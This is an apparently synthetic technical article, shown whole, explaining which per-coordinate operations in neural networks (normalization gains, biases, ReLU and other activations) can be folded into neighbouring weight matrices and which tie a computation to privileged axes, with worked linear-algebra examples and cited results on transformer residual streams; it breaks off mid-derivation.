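# Foldable and symmetry-breaking per-coordinate operations in neural networks

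## Hidden vectors, their coordinates and privileged bases

A neural network computes in stages and stores the intermediate result between stages as a list of numbers called a hidden vector. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying this vector by large matrices of learned weights, which mix every coordinate with every other. Between these multiplications, the network applies operations that take much less computation and treat each coordinate separately, such as multiplying the first number by 1.3 and the second by 0.8, adding a constant to the third, or setting the fourth to zero if it is negative. Some of these per-coordinate operations are foldable, meaning that an engineer can absorb them into a neighbouring weight matrix without changing the network's function. Others are symmetry-breaking, meaning that no adjustment of the weights can eliminate them and that they tie the computation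 to one particular set of axes.

The difference matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes from its weights and internal activity. Single coordinates of a hidden vector are a sensible place to start looking only if its axes are not arbitrary. Otherwise, coordinate 512 deserves no more attention than a random direction.

### A picture in two dimensions

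Take a hidden vector with only two coordinates, $h = (5, 0)$. A weight matrix turns it into new numbers by taking weighted sums, one for each row of the matrix, so the row $(1, 2)$ gives $1\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 0 = 5$. A change of basis describes the same vectors with respect to different axes, and an invertible matrix carries it out. A rotation is a change of basis that preserves lengths and angles (reflections count too). Its matrix $Q$ is orthogonal, which means that its transpose undoes it: $Q^\top Q = I$. The matrix

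$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends $h$ to $(3, 4)$, whose length is still 5. The old row $(1, 2)$ would now give 11, which is wrong. But multiply the row by $Q^\top$ and it becomes $(-1, 2)$, and $-1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 4 = 5$ again. Both the vector and the weights look completely different, and the result is the same.

A diagonal matrix is zero off its diagonal, so it multiplies each coordinate by its own number. The result usually depends on whether the matrix is applied before or after a rotation. Let $D$ double the first coordinate and leave the second alone. Rotating $h$ and then applying $D$ gives $(6, 4)$, but applying $D$ first gives $(6, 8)$. The order would stop mattering only if $D$ multiplied both coordinates by the same number. A gain, the learned vector of multipliers in most normalization layers, is a diagonal matrix of this kind.

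### One transformer block

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one hidden vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). This vector is the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a column looked up in a matrix, and a long series of sublayers then adds to it. A sublayer is either an attention unit, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward unit, also called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Each one reads the stream, normalizes what it has read, applies its own computation $f$, and adds the result back:

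$$x \leftarrow x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

After the last sublayer, the model applies one more normalization, and an unembedding matrix then turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. This arrangement is called pre-norm. The original transformer was post-norm, $x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + f(x))$, which normalizes the stream itself. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives both formulas and attributes the switch to exploding gradients, which made post-norm training unstable. Pre-norm has since become the default in large language models.

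Two normalizations are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, subtracted the mean of the coordinates, divided by their standard deviation, and then applied a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i,\qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d x_j,\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d (x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling did the useful work and the centering did little. They dropped the mean:

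$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d x_j^2}.$$

In the RMSNorm experiments, quality held up and running time fell by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. When the coordinates already average zero, the normalizing steps in LayerNorm and RMSNorm are identical. RMSNorm has largely replaced LayerNorm, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the open-weight families that use it. Both original papers normalized the *output* of a weight matrix, just before a nonlinearity, whereas a pre-norm transformer normalizes the stream before it enters the weight matrices. The formula is the same in both positions, but the gain is followed by a nonlinearity in the first and by weight matrices in the second.

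Without its gain, RMSNorm commutes with rotations. The vectors $(5,0)$ and $(3,4)$ have the same length and therefore the same RMS, about 3.54. They normalize to $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0.85, 1.13)$, and $Q$ maps the first of these to the second. LayerNorm does not commute with rotations, even without gain or bias. It sends the two vectors to $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and $Q$ does not map one to the other. Centering causes this. It removes the component along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, but does not single out the coordinate axes. Because centering is a fixed linear map, it can be folded into the matrices that write to the stream.

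### Why a rotation of the stream leaves no trace

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observed that every sublayer reads the residual stream through a dense matrix and writes to it through another. They concluded that one could rotate the stream, rotate all the matrices touching it to match, and get the same model. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, turned this into a theorem for networks whose sublayers are joined by gain-free RMSNorm. Write $W_E$ for the embedding, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ for a sublayer's reading and writing matrices, $b_{\text{out}}$ for its output bias, and $W_U$ for the unembedding. Pick any orthogonal $Q$ and replace

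$$W_E \to QW_E,\quad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}},\quad b_{\text{out}} \to Qb_{\text{out}},\quad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top,\quad W_U \to W_UQ^\top.$$

The embedding now outputs $Qx$ instead of $x$. Normalization divides by a length that the rotation does not change, so it returns $Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$. The reading matrix then computes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x) = W_{\text{in}}\mathrm{Norm}(x)$, the same values as before. Because these values are unchanged, the argument needs no assumption about the nonlinearity inside the sublayer, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit in its summary of the invariance. The writing matrix returns the old output rotated by $Q$, and adding this to the stream gives $Q$ times the old sum. The next sublayer therefore also receives the old stream rotated by $Q$, and at the end $W_UQ^\top$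 removes the rotation.

The whole network must use the same $Q$ because each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream. If one sublayer's output were still in the old coordinates, it would be added to a sum expressed in the new ones.

Without normalization, any invertible matrix can be used to change the basis of the stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this for word embeddings, where applying an invertible $M$ to the embedding and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow leaves the model identical. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues similarly spoke of "arbitrary" linear reading and writing. With normalization in the path, only rotations and an overall scale are possible. For example, the matrix $D$ from above stretches $(5,0)$ to length 10 and leaves $(0,5)$ at length 5, so RMSNorm would divide these two inputs by different amounts, and no fixed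 matrix further on can correct a factor that varies with the input. Rotations are still enough to make the individual axes of the stream arbitrary.

Numerical tests agree with the algebra. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), rotating the stream and compensating in the reading matrices reproduces the network's computation to about one part in $10^{14}$, while the same rotation without compensation changes the function. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a trained language model of 200 million parameters whose normalization had a single shared scale in place of a gain vector. The test loss, initially about 3.02 nats, changed by far less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. Because a compensated rotation preserves the outputs, it also preserves the training loss.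 Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *ARO* to derive a method for updating weights during training.

### Three things "privileged" can mean

A privileged basis is, loosely, a set of special axes. Researchers use the phrase for at least three different claims, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

One claim is that the network's architecture singles out the axes, whatever values its weights take. The usual example is the activation function ReLU, which sets negative coordinates to zero. ReLU leaves $(0,5)$ unchanged, and rotating the result by $Q$ gives $(-4,3)$. Rotating first and then applying ReLU gives $(0,3)$. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) uses "privileged basis" in this sense, for directions that the structure of a function makes distinct. Such a claim can be settled by algebra, without data. By this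 standard, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues classified tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream, queries, keys and values as having none.

Training can also privilege axes that the architecture does not. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, scales the update of each weight separately, so the path of training depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. After running training experiments, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that Adam was the main cause of the odd behaviour of certain coordinates in the residual stream, but they did not reach a firm conclusion.

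Another claim, this one purely empirical, is that measured activations line up with the axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. The study fed two models the same 627 sentences, matched each coordinate of one to its best-correlated coordinate in the other, and measured the correlation of the matched pairs on held-out sentences. It then randomly rotated one model's activations and repeated the procedure. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should not lower the correlation. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in all 12 model pairs. The best rotation found by a search did far better than the native axes. Matching against brain recordings and against linguistic features gave the same ordering,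 with the native axes between random rotations and the best one found, which is why the paper calls them "partially canonical".

The effect is small but hard to dismiss, and it appears in the residual stream, where the rotation argument gives no reason to expect it. In a comparison of same-sized models trained from different seeds, the gap between native and rotated axes also grew during training, from about 0.003 at random initialization (not distinguishable from zero) to about 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues infer that any architectural contribution is small. This agrees with the algebra for the residual stream, but judging an architecture's contribution from untrained models would be risky in general, because features are unlikely to line up with any axes, even privileged ones, when the weights are random.

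Conversely, Elhage and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an architecture may privilege a basis while the features a network learns, the properties of the input it represents, do not align with it. The word "privileged" is also starting to be used for things other than bases. In a LessWrong post, Guda applies it to the way activity in the residual stream is organized around the direction of the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes with the input and is not a coordinate axis.

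### Kurtosis as a detector

The most common quick test for the empirical kind of privilege looks for a few coordinates that are much larger than the rest. Take one token's hidden vector, treat its $d$ coordinates as a sample with mean $\mu$, and compute the kurtosis

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

A Gaussian distribution has kurtosis 3, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. Kurtosis is very sensitive to extreme values because it depends on fourth powers. For example, a vector with 999 coordinates equal to plus or minus 1 and one equal to 20 has a kurtosis of about 82.

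Randomly rotating that vector lowers its kurtosis to about 3. The rotation sends any fixed vector to a random direction, and one can draw a random direction by sampling every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian, then rescaling the result to the desired length. The new coordinates therefore look like Gaussian draws, however lopsided the old ones were. (Without subtracting the mean, the expected kurtosis is exactly $3d/(d+2)$, or 2.994 for 1,000 coordinates.) The rotation spreads the size of the coordinate that was 20 across all 1,000 coordinates.

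In the 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues averaged this kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions among its 1,280, counting any coordinate that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the average kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

A high kurtosis is good evidence that the activations are not in a random basis, though it doesn't show whether architecture or training is responsible. A kurtosis of 3 is much weaker evidence that the basis is random. If every coordinate carried its own meaningful feature, perfectly aligned with its axis, and the features had Gaussian values of similar size, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah raise this case and think it unlikely because they expect most features to be sparse, that is, near zero on most inputs.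 That sparsity is an assumption, which measuring kurtosis does not establish. Kurtosis also cannot rule out a basis privileged by the architecture, since ReLU's effect depends on the choice of axes whatever the distribution of its inputs.

Published kurtosis figures also can't always be compared directly. He, Noci and colleagues, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compute kurtosis over the norms of neuron activations, while de Varda and colleagues compute it over the weights of a linear readout fitted to the activations. The two figures measure related properties on different scales.

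### The gain that was left out

The rotation argument above relied on a normalization without gains, and most real models have them. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, depends on the argument and states the condition plainly: it holds so long as no rescaling happens inside RMSNorm. The remedy there is to absorb the gain into the adjacent weight matrices first. If $n$ is the normalized vector before the gain, then

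$$W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n = (W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g))\,n,$$

and the bracket is just another dense matrix. The gain does not commute with rotations, and on its own it looks like a clear case of an operation that marks out the axes. With a free matrix right behind it, it does no such thing. ReLU also has a matrix behind it, and there the same move fails. Which per-coordinate operations, then, defeat the rotation argument, and which only seem to?

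## A test for whether a per-coordinate operation can be folded away

Neither a gain nor ReLU commutes with rotations, so commuting cannot be what separates them. What matters is whether the matrices next to the operation can take over its work exactly, for every input. They can when three conditions hold:

1. The operation is affine: it multiplies each coordinate by one number and adds another, and these numbers do not depend on the input.
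2. On every path the signal takes, a free linear map is adjacent to the operation. This means a dense weight matrix that may take any value and that no other part of the network shares.
3. No normalization or nonlinearity stands between the operation and that matrix.

This test combines results from several sources, and no single publication states it in quite this form. Part of it comes from work on compressing networks to run on cheaper hardware. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) derives the fold for fixed coefficients, and *To Fold or Not to Fold* (2022) identifies which network layouts permit it. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the gains of a transformer's normalization layers into the matrices that follow. The mathematics of what can pass through a nonlinearity comes from *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* by Godfrey, Brown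 and colleagues (2022).

### Deriving the fold

Write the operation as $Dh + b$, where $h$ is the hidden vector, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers and $b$ is a vector of shifts. If a matrix $W$ reads the result, then

$$W(Dh + b) = (WD)h + Wb.$$

An engineer can therefore store $WD$ in place of $W$, add $Wb$ to the layer's bias and delete the operation. Multiplying $W$ by $D$ on the right rescales the column of $W$ for each coordinate. For example, let $W$ be the single row $(1, 2)$, let $D$ double the first coordinate, and take $h = (3, 4)$ and $b = (1, 0)$. The operation gives $Dh + b = (7, 4)$, and multiplying by $W$ gives 15. In the folded version, $WD = (2, 2)$, so $WDh = 14$, and adding $Wb = 1$ also gives 15. If the layer had no bias, it needs one to hold $Wb$.

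The fold also works upstream. If the preceding layer computes $h = Vx + a$, then

$$D(Vx + a) + b = (DV)x + (Da + b),$$

and $D$ rescales the rows of $V$. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* applies this to batch normalization, a layer common in image networks that standardizes each coordinate with a mean and variance taken over many examples. Once training is over, the mean $m_j$, the variance $v_j$, the learned gain $\gamma_j$ and the learned bias $\beta_j$ of coordinate $j$ are all fixed numbers. The layer multiplies by $c_j$ and adds $d_j$, where

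$$c_j = \frac{\gamma_j}{\sqrt{v_j + \epsilon}}, \qquad d_j = \beta_j - c_j m_j,$$

and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The whole layer disappears into the matrix before it.

During training, the same layer computes its mean and variance from the current batch, so its coefficients depend on the input and no fixed matrix can replace it. Gates cannot be folded for the same reason, and neither can the normalizing step in LayerNorm and RMSNorm, whose divisor changes with the input. In those two layers, only the gain and bias applied after the division are candidates for folding.

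### Why every path counts

Networks often multiply the same vector by several matrices. An attention unit computes queries, keys and values from its normalized input with a separate matrix for each, and all three have to absorb $D$. If another part of the network uses the vector without first multiplying it by a matrix, $D$ cannot be absorbed on that path.

Folding the operation upstream into $V$ also rescales the input to any branch that uses the output of $V$ but skips the operation. *To Fold or Not to Fold* treats the network as a graph and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for removing a batch normalization layer. Its algorithm folds the layer into the matrices that feed it, then applies the inverse correction to matrices on the other branches. This correction divides by the gain, so it cannot be applied when the gain is zero.

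Residual connections create the same kind of dependence, so the whole residual stream had to share one rotation. Godfrey and colleagues state the same constraint for networks in general and found no equivalent result for layers inside a residual block. Shared weights also create this dependence. An attention unit runs several copies of its computation, called heads, in parallel. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates value vectors to make them easier to store at low precision, therefore has to use one rotation for all the heads in a group.

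### Why nothing may stand in between

Rotating a vector before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating it afterward, but this is not true of stretching it unevenly with a gain, as the earlier example with $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$ showed. *KroQuant* (2026) tested rotations numerically on several kinds of normalization by normalizing a randomly rotated input, rotating the result back and comparing it with the ordinary output. The largest discrepancy was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, compared with 0.92 for LayerNorm and 1.3 for batch normalization.

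However, this comparison is stricter than necessary for folding, because it requires the same rotation on both sides. Batch normalization fails it but can still be folded away completely after training.

A nonlinearity can block a fold on one side but not the other. Suppose we insert a rotation $R$ after the nonlinearity of a feed-forward unit and cancel it with $R^\top$ just before the next matrix. The next matrix can absorb $R^\top$. But as *GaugeQuant* notes, the weights cannot fully absorb $R$, because it would have to move back through the nonlinearity to reach the previous matrix. The network would therefore have to apply $R$ every time it runs.

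The ban on nonlinearities is slightly too strict for positive gains. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) uses the fact that $\mathrm{ReLU}(sx) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for any $s \ge 0$, so a positive gain in front of ReLU can be moved past it and folded into the next matrix. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes how engineers scale a coordinate in one layer by $s_i$ and compensate with $1/s_i$ in the next, choosing $s_i$ so that rounding the weights does less damage. Other piecewise-linear activations also let positive scales through if their breakpoints may move. For instance, an activation that clips its output at 6 would have to clip at $6/s$ instead. A negative gain cannot pass through ReLU, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is not a fixed multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

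### The intertwiner group

To say exactly what can pass through an operation, Godfrey and colleagues defined its intertwiner group. For an operation $\sigma$ on vectors with $n$ coordinates, this is

$$G_\sigma = \{A \in GL_n : \text{some } B \in GL_n \text{ satisfies } \sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \text{ for all } x\},$$

where $GL_n$ is the set of invertible $n \times n$ matrices. The matrix $A$ changes the basis before the operation, and $B$ is the equivalent change afterwards. They need not be equal. If $A$ belongs to the group, one can replace the preceding weights $W_1$ and bias $b_1$ by $AW_1$ and $Ab_1$, replace the following weights $W_2$ by $W_2B^{-1}$, and get the same network function. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) derives weight symmetries from the same kind of equation.

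A constant gain with no zeros passes this test for every $A$. Since $DAx = (DAD^{-1})\,Dx$, the matching matrix is $B = DAD^{-1}$. Take the rotation $Q$ from the two-dimensional example above and the $D$ that doubles the first coordinate:

$$DQD^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -1.6 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $D$ to $(5, 0)$ gives $(10, 0)$, and this matrix sends $(10, 0)$ to $(6, 4)$, the same result as rotating first and then applying $D$. The matrix shrinks a vector of length 10 to one of length about 7.2, so it is not a rotation. A dense weight matrix can still absorb it, but it could not be moved through a normalization layer in between.

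ReLU fails this test. It sends $(-1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. Rotating $(-1, 1)$ counterclockwise by 45 degrees gives $(-\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU sends to $(0, 0)$. The matrix $B$ would therefore have to send $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$, but no invertible matrix sends a nonzero vector to zero.

A more complicated correction would not help either. The vector $(-2, 2)$ also ends up at $(0, 0)$ if rotated first, whereas without the rotation ReLU sends it to $(0, 2)$. Rotating first therefore makes ReLU give the same output for two inputs it would otherwise keep distinct, and nothing later in the network can recover the difference from that output. The only rotations and reflections of the plane that pass through ReLU are the identity and the swap of the two coordinates.

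The same restriction applies far beyond ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues proved that if $\sigma$ applies one function to every coordinate, and this function is differentiable except at finitely many points and its graph is not a straight line, then every $A$ in the group is a permutation-and-scaling matrix. Such a matrix only reorders coordinates and multiplies each by a nonzero number. The proof differentiates coordinate $i$ of the defining equation with respect to $x_j$:

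$$a_{ij}\,\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}x_k\Big) = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(x_j).$$

Suppose row $i$ of $A$ had two nonzero entries, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$. Hold $x_j$ fixed and vary $x_k$. The right side stays the same while the argument on the left takes every real value, so $\sigma'$ would be constant and the graph of $\sigma$ would be a straight line. Each row therefore has just one nonzero entry, and because $A$ is invertible, these entries are in different columns.

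The last step is to find the allowed scales, and checking one coordinate is enough. The table gives the results of Godfrey and colleagues, with an added row for the constant gain.

| Operation | Changes of basis $A$ that pass | Matching $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, $x$ | Every invertible matrix | $A$ |
| Constant gain without zeros, $Dx$ | Every invertible matrix | $DAD^{-1}$ |
| Polynomial, $x^d$ with $d \ge 2$ | Permutations with any nonzero scales | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $d$ |
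| ReLU | Permutations with positive scales | $A$ |
| Gaussian bump (RBF), proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$ | Permutations with sign flips | $A$ with each entry made positive |
| Sigmoid, $e^x/(1+e^x)$ | Permutations | $A$ |

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, has the same group as ReLU. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) note in *Relative Representations* that the restriction to permutations and scalings also covers GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU is even more restricted, because it allows no scaling. It multiplies $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. Scaling by $\lambda$ would require a fixed $\mu$ such that $\lambda\Phi(\lambda x) = \mu\Phi(x)$ for every $x$. Setting $x = 0$ gives $\lambda = \mu$, so $\Phi(\lambda x) = \Phi(x)$ for every $x$, and therefore $\lambda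 = 1$.

The group also determines which axes are special. Godfrey and colleagues proved that ReLU's group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that preserve the set of positive coordinate half-axes. Any finite set of rays that the whole group preserves must lie along the coordinate axes. In this precise sense, ReLU ties a computation to its axes. A constant gain does not, because its group contains every invertible matrix.

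### Biases and zero gains

Applied literally, the definition gives the wrong answer for a bias. If $\sigma(x) = x + b$, then $Ax + b = B(x + b)$ has to hold for all $x$, which forces $B = A$ and $Ab = b$. Only matrices that leave $b$ where it is would qualify, even though a bias is plainly foldable. The trouble is that $B$ may multiply but may not add. If the correction can be an affine map, $y \mapsto By + c$, then

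$$Ax + b = A(x + b) + (b - Ab),$$

and every $A$ qualifies, with $c = b - Ab$. The bias of the next layer can absorb $c$, so affine corrections are the right ones to allow in networks with biases.

Allowing additive constants also enlarges the symmetry group of some true nonlinearities. The sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, so flipping a coordinate's sign is possible if the next layer can add the 1. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) studies a broader class of relations, in which shifted and scaled copies of an activation add up to a constant. Some of these relations are not changes of basis. For example, a ReLU clipped at 1 satisfies $\rho(t) = \tfrac12\rho(2t) + \tfrac12\rho(2t - 1)$, so two neurons can replace one.

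Particular weights can allow further parameter changes that leave the network's function the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU neuron whose incoming weight is zero. The neuron outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or $-1$, though no rescaling relates the two settings. The intertwiner group therefore describes the changes of basis an operation allows whatever the surrounding weights are, but not every way two networks can compute the same function.

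A gain of zero causes a different mismatch. If $D$ multiplies the second coordinate by zero, $D^{-1}$ does not exist, so the formula $DAD^{-1}$ cannot be used. The fold still works, because $WD$ is an ordinary matrix whose second column is zero, and one can still rotate the input after folding and compensate in $WD$. However, the fold cannot be reversed, since $WD$ no longer contains the second column of $W$. This does not affect the network's outputs, but it matters to anyone who wants to recover the original weights or undo the gain on a branch that skipped it.

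### Degrees between the extremes

A constant gain allows every invertible change of basis, a sigmoid allows only reordering, and several cases fall in between. The last column of the table below gives the number of free continuous parameters in the change of basis for a vector of 128 coordinates.

| Changes of basis allowed | Where this occurs | Continuous choices |
|---|---|---|
| All invertible maps | Constant gains; value vectors; queries and keys without rotary encoding | 16,384 |
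| Rotations | RMSNorm without its gain; radial activations | 8,128 |
| Scaled rotations within pairs of coordinates | Queries and keys with rotary encoding | 128 |
| Permutations with positive scales | ReLU | 128 |
| Permutations with sign flips | Tanh | 0 |
| Permutations | Sigmoid, GELU | 0 |

Some nonlinear operations allow exactly the rotations, so a nonlinearity does not have to single out axes. A radial activation $\sigma(z) = f(\lVert z \rVert)\,z$ rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends only on its length, so it commutes with rotations, as Zhao and colleagues show. RMSNorm without its gain is the case $f(r) = \sqrt{d}/r$, and its output also stays the same when the input is multiplied by a positive number. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) proposes activation functions designed to commute with all rotations, so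 that no direction in the layer is distinguished. ReLU ties the computation to particular axes because it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately.

Attention can allow all invertible maps or far fewer, depending on how it encodes position. It scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query vector $q$ with the other's key vector $k$. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible $\Lambda$ and the key matrix by $\Lambda^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse, leaves the score unchanged because $(\Lambda q)^\top(\Lambda^{-\top}k) = q^\top k$. A similar change works for value vectors, since attention only takes weighted sums of them before applying the output matrix, which can undo the change.

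Many language models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out how much freedom this leaves in the choice of basis. The score becomes $q^\top R(\tau)k$, where $R(\tau)$ is the rotation for two tokens $\tau$ positions apart. A change of basis preserves the score at every distance only if it commutes with every $R(\tau)$. Because the pairs rotate at different rates, it cannot mix one pair with another. Within a pair, it can only rotate the coordinates and scale them uniformly. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs, each with one angle and one scale, so the change of basis has 128 free parameters.

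ReLU also leaves 128, but it fixes every axis, so only the positive scale of each axis and the order of the coordinates remain free. Rotary encoding fixes the 64 planes and leaves the axes inside each plane arbitrary.

One transformer therefore contains several degrees, and Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation must specify where in the network the analyst reads it. Their example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosine similarity between them. Even under rotary encoding, one can stretch some pairs of coordinates in the keys and shrink the same pairs in the queries without changing any attention score, but doing so changes the cosines. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could therefore lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. This shows that the cosines are properties of one particular set of weights,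 though not that KeyDiff works badly.

Even where every invertible map is allowed, researchers disagree about whether to ignore all of them when comparing networks. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), Raghu and colleagues argued that a comparison should ignore any invertible linear map, since a following linear layer could reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is not invariant to such maps, and that with more coordinates than inputs, a comparison that ignores them would count all full-rank representations as equivalent. Both positions are compatible with the algebra, which concerns what a network computes and not how training found its weights.

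### A rotation penalty in trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether a real network could recover from a change of basis. They trained a five-layer convolutional network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network had no residual connections, and they omitted the usual batch normalization to stay close to the theory. It classified about 87 percent of the validation images correctly.

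They then chose a layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a matrix $A$, just before the ReLU. $A$ was either a random member of ReLU's intertwiner group, which reorders the channels and scales them by positive numbers, or a random rotation. They froze the network up to and including that layer, trained the later layers for another 50 epochs and measured the drop in accuracy, which they called the rotation penalty. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

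The penalty was significantly smaller for the transformations compatible with ReLU, as the algebra predicts. A change to the next weight matrix can undo these transformations exactly, so further training only has to reach that solution or one as good. No such change exists for a random rotation, but later layers can still learn to use the features the rotated layer provides. The penalty therefore reflects how well the network adapts as well as how much information ReLU has destroyed. The proof above does not depend on this experiment, which adds evidence that the difference is large enough to affect accuracy in a trained network, at least in a small image classifier.

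In a second experiment, Godfrey and colleagues tested how much of the difference between separately trained networks these symmetries explain. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through an added layer, using 32 pairs of networks with an average accuracy of 91.3 percent. When the added layer could be any affine map of the channels, the combined network nearly matched the originals. When it could only reorder and positively rescale the channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. ReLU's symmetries explain much of the difference between the networks, but clearly not all of it.

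Godfrey and colleagues caution that their theory leaves out weight decay and any implicit bias of the training algorithm. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which can break a symmetry of the network's function. For instance, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 10 and 0.1. The squares sum to 2 for the first neuron and 100.01 for the second, so weight decay penalises the second more.

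## Gains and biases in normalization layers placed before a sublayer

In a pre-norm transformer, each normalization layer sits on a side branch. The residual stream continues past it unchanged, and only the sublayer reads the normalized copy. Every path from the layer's gain therefore leads straight into weight matrices, and the gain passes the folding test. (A post-norm layer puts its gain on the stream itself, which is a harder case.)

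### Folding the gain of RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by that coordinate's gain. Take $x = (3, 4)$, a gain of $g = (2, 0.5)$ and a reading matrix with the single row $W = (1, 1)$. The root mean square is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.536$, so the division gives $n = (0.849, 1.131)$. Multiplying by the gain gives $(1.697, 0.566)$, and $W$ adds these two numbers to get 2.263.

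Folding the gain replaces $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g) = (2, 0.5)$, which acts directly on $n$. The result is again $2 \cdot 0.849 + 0.5 \cdot 1.131 = 2.263$. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (2024) uses this replacement to save memory during fine-tuning, and the normalization layer then only does the division.

The gain before an attention unit can be folded into the query, key and value matrices, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes. Before most current feed-forward units, the gain can be folded into two matrices, gate and up. The unit passes the output of one of them through a nonlinearity, then multiplies the two outputs together. The gain of the last normalization layer can be folded into the unembedding matrix, but a model that reuses its embedding matrix there needs a separate copy first. Gains in different layers don't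 have to match, because each one is on its own branch.

Since the query and key matrices both absorb the gain, it enters every attention score twice. Leaving out position encoding and biases, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$n_i^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_Q^\top W_K\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n_j.$$

Doubling the gain of one coordinate therefore quadruples the term that multiplies that coordinate of one token by the same coordinate of the other. Someone who reads $W_Q^\top W_K$ without the gain could badly misjudge which coordinates matter.

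### What the division still allows

Rotations pass through the division, as shown earlier, and so does an overall change of scale. No other linear change of basis does. To see why, write the division as $N(x) = \sqrt{d}\,x/\lVert x \rVert$ and suppose that applying $A$ before it has the same effect as applying some $B$ after it. Then $N(Ax) = B\,N(x)$ for every nonzero $x$, which rearranges to

$$Bx = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert Ax \rVert}\,Ax.$$

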